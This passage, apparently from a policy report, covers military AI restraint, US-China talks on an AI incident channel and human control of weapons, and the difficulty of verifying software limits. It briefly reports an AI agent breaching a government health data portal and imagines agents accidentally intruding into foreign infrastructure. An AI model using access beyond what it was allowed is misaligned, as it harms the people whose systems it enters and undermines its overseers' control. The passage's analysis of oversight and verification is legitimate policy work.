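Commanders have their own reasons to reject tools they can't rely on. In 2007 the US Army sent three armed, remote-controlled robots called SWORDS to Iraq, but soldiers never fired them in combat. The robots had made unintended movements in earlier tests. According to Bondar and Mande, Russia spent 20 years developing a command system but has largely shelved it in favour of simpler tools that solve problems at the front.

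An unreliable weapon can also harm the army that uses it. It may waste ammunition, reveal a position or attack friendly forces, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003. Armies therefore have a selfish reason to test their weapons, even if no treaty requires it.

This restraint works less well when other people suffer the consequences. If an agent labels a foreign family's car as a military vehicle, the army that strikes it may never learn of the mistake. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. The number of Maven users roughly doubled during the war with Iran, which shows how quickly use can grow in wartime, but not whether commanders became less careful.

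Even if the first three steps of the race argument are right, the fourth doesn't follow for every control. Letting one service accept another's certification of the same model saves time with little loss of safety. Skipping the test that measures how often the model mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher also saves time, but the army then doesn't know how useful the weapon is.

### Attempts at restraint

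In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't set up any way to verify this. Two years earlier Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment, which also covered actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision. The broader wording matters because if an AI orchestrator wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president could make the final decision personally and still start a war by mistake.

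The Trump administration has opened its own talks with China on AI. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit in Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions of the agreement from both governments, although the White House wrote "SI" where China wrote "AI".

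A channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a misunderstanding that Christopher LaRoche describes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The risk is real, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

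Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on when to notify each other. They would probably also need technical staff for it.

China's record with military hotlines is not encouraging. It suspended one with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but contacts were limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication in general.

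Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who created the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

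The difference is large because the narrower version could allow an orchestrator to choose hundreds of individual targets once a general had approved the campaign. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

VOA reports that the promise also appears in no written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but there is no public sign yet that they have done so or that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit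 in Miami in mid-December.

Wider agreements have lost the support of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding declaration, according to Reuters. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The United States and China declined to sign, although both had endorsed a statement at the first of these summits in 2023. Ukraine signed, so even a country at war may accept some commitments, at least when they restrict it little. The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules either.

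### Why software limits are hard to verify

Limits on autonomous weapons software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. But an army can delete a targeting program in front of an inspector and later restore it from a copy. Two physically identical drones may also run different software, so that one waits for an operator to choose a target and the other doesn't.

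Suppose an inspector examines a copy of an orchestrator and finds that it always asks for approval. To check whether a computer in the field has the same program, the inspector can compare the two copies' *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the program. This works only if the inspector can reach that computer and trust the hash it reports. The orchestrator's behaviour also depends on its permissions, which staff can change without altering the program.

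Even honest governments would be reluctant to allow such inspections. A rival that learned how an orchestrator recognises a launcher could disguise its own launchers, or make a school bus look like a launcher. Watching the systems from outside reveals less. For example, if a drone attacks after jamming has cut its radio link, it was probably acting on its own at that moment, but an operator may have chosen the target before the link failed.

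In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest limiting things that inspectors can see, such as a weapon's physical features, its behaviour, or the large computing centres that train advanced models. For example, two countries could agree to keep armed drones with no radio receiver out of a disputed strait. An inspector could check a captured drone for a receiver, although finding one wouldn't prove that anyone was using it. Computing centres are easier to find, but limits on training wouldn't affect a model that an army already has.

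States can more easily believe each other's promises to limit military AI when each would want to keep its promise anyway. Neither the United States nor China wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep a person in charge of its own launch decision whatever the other does. An army that thinks autonomous drones will win a battle has no such reason to hold back, and its rival has little way to find out beforehand whether it will use them.
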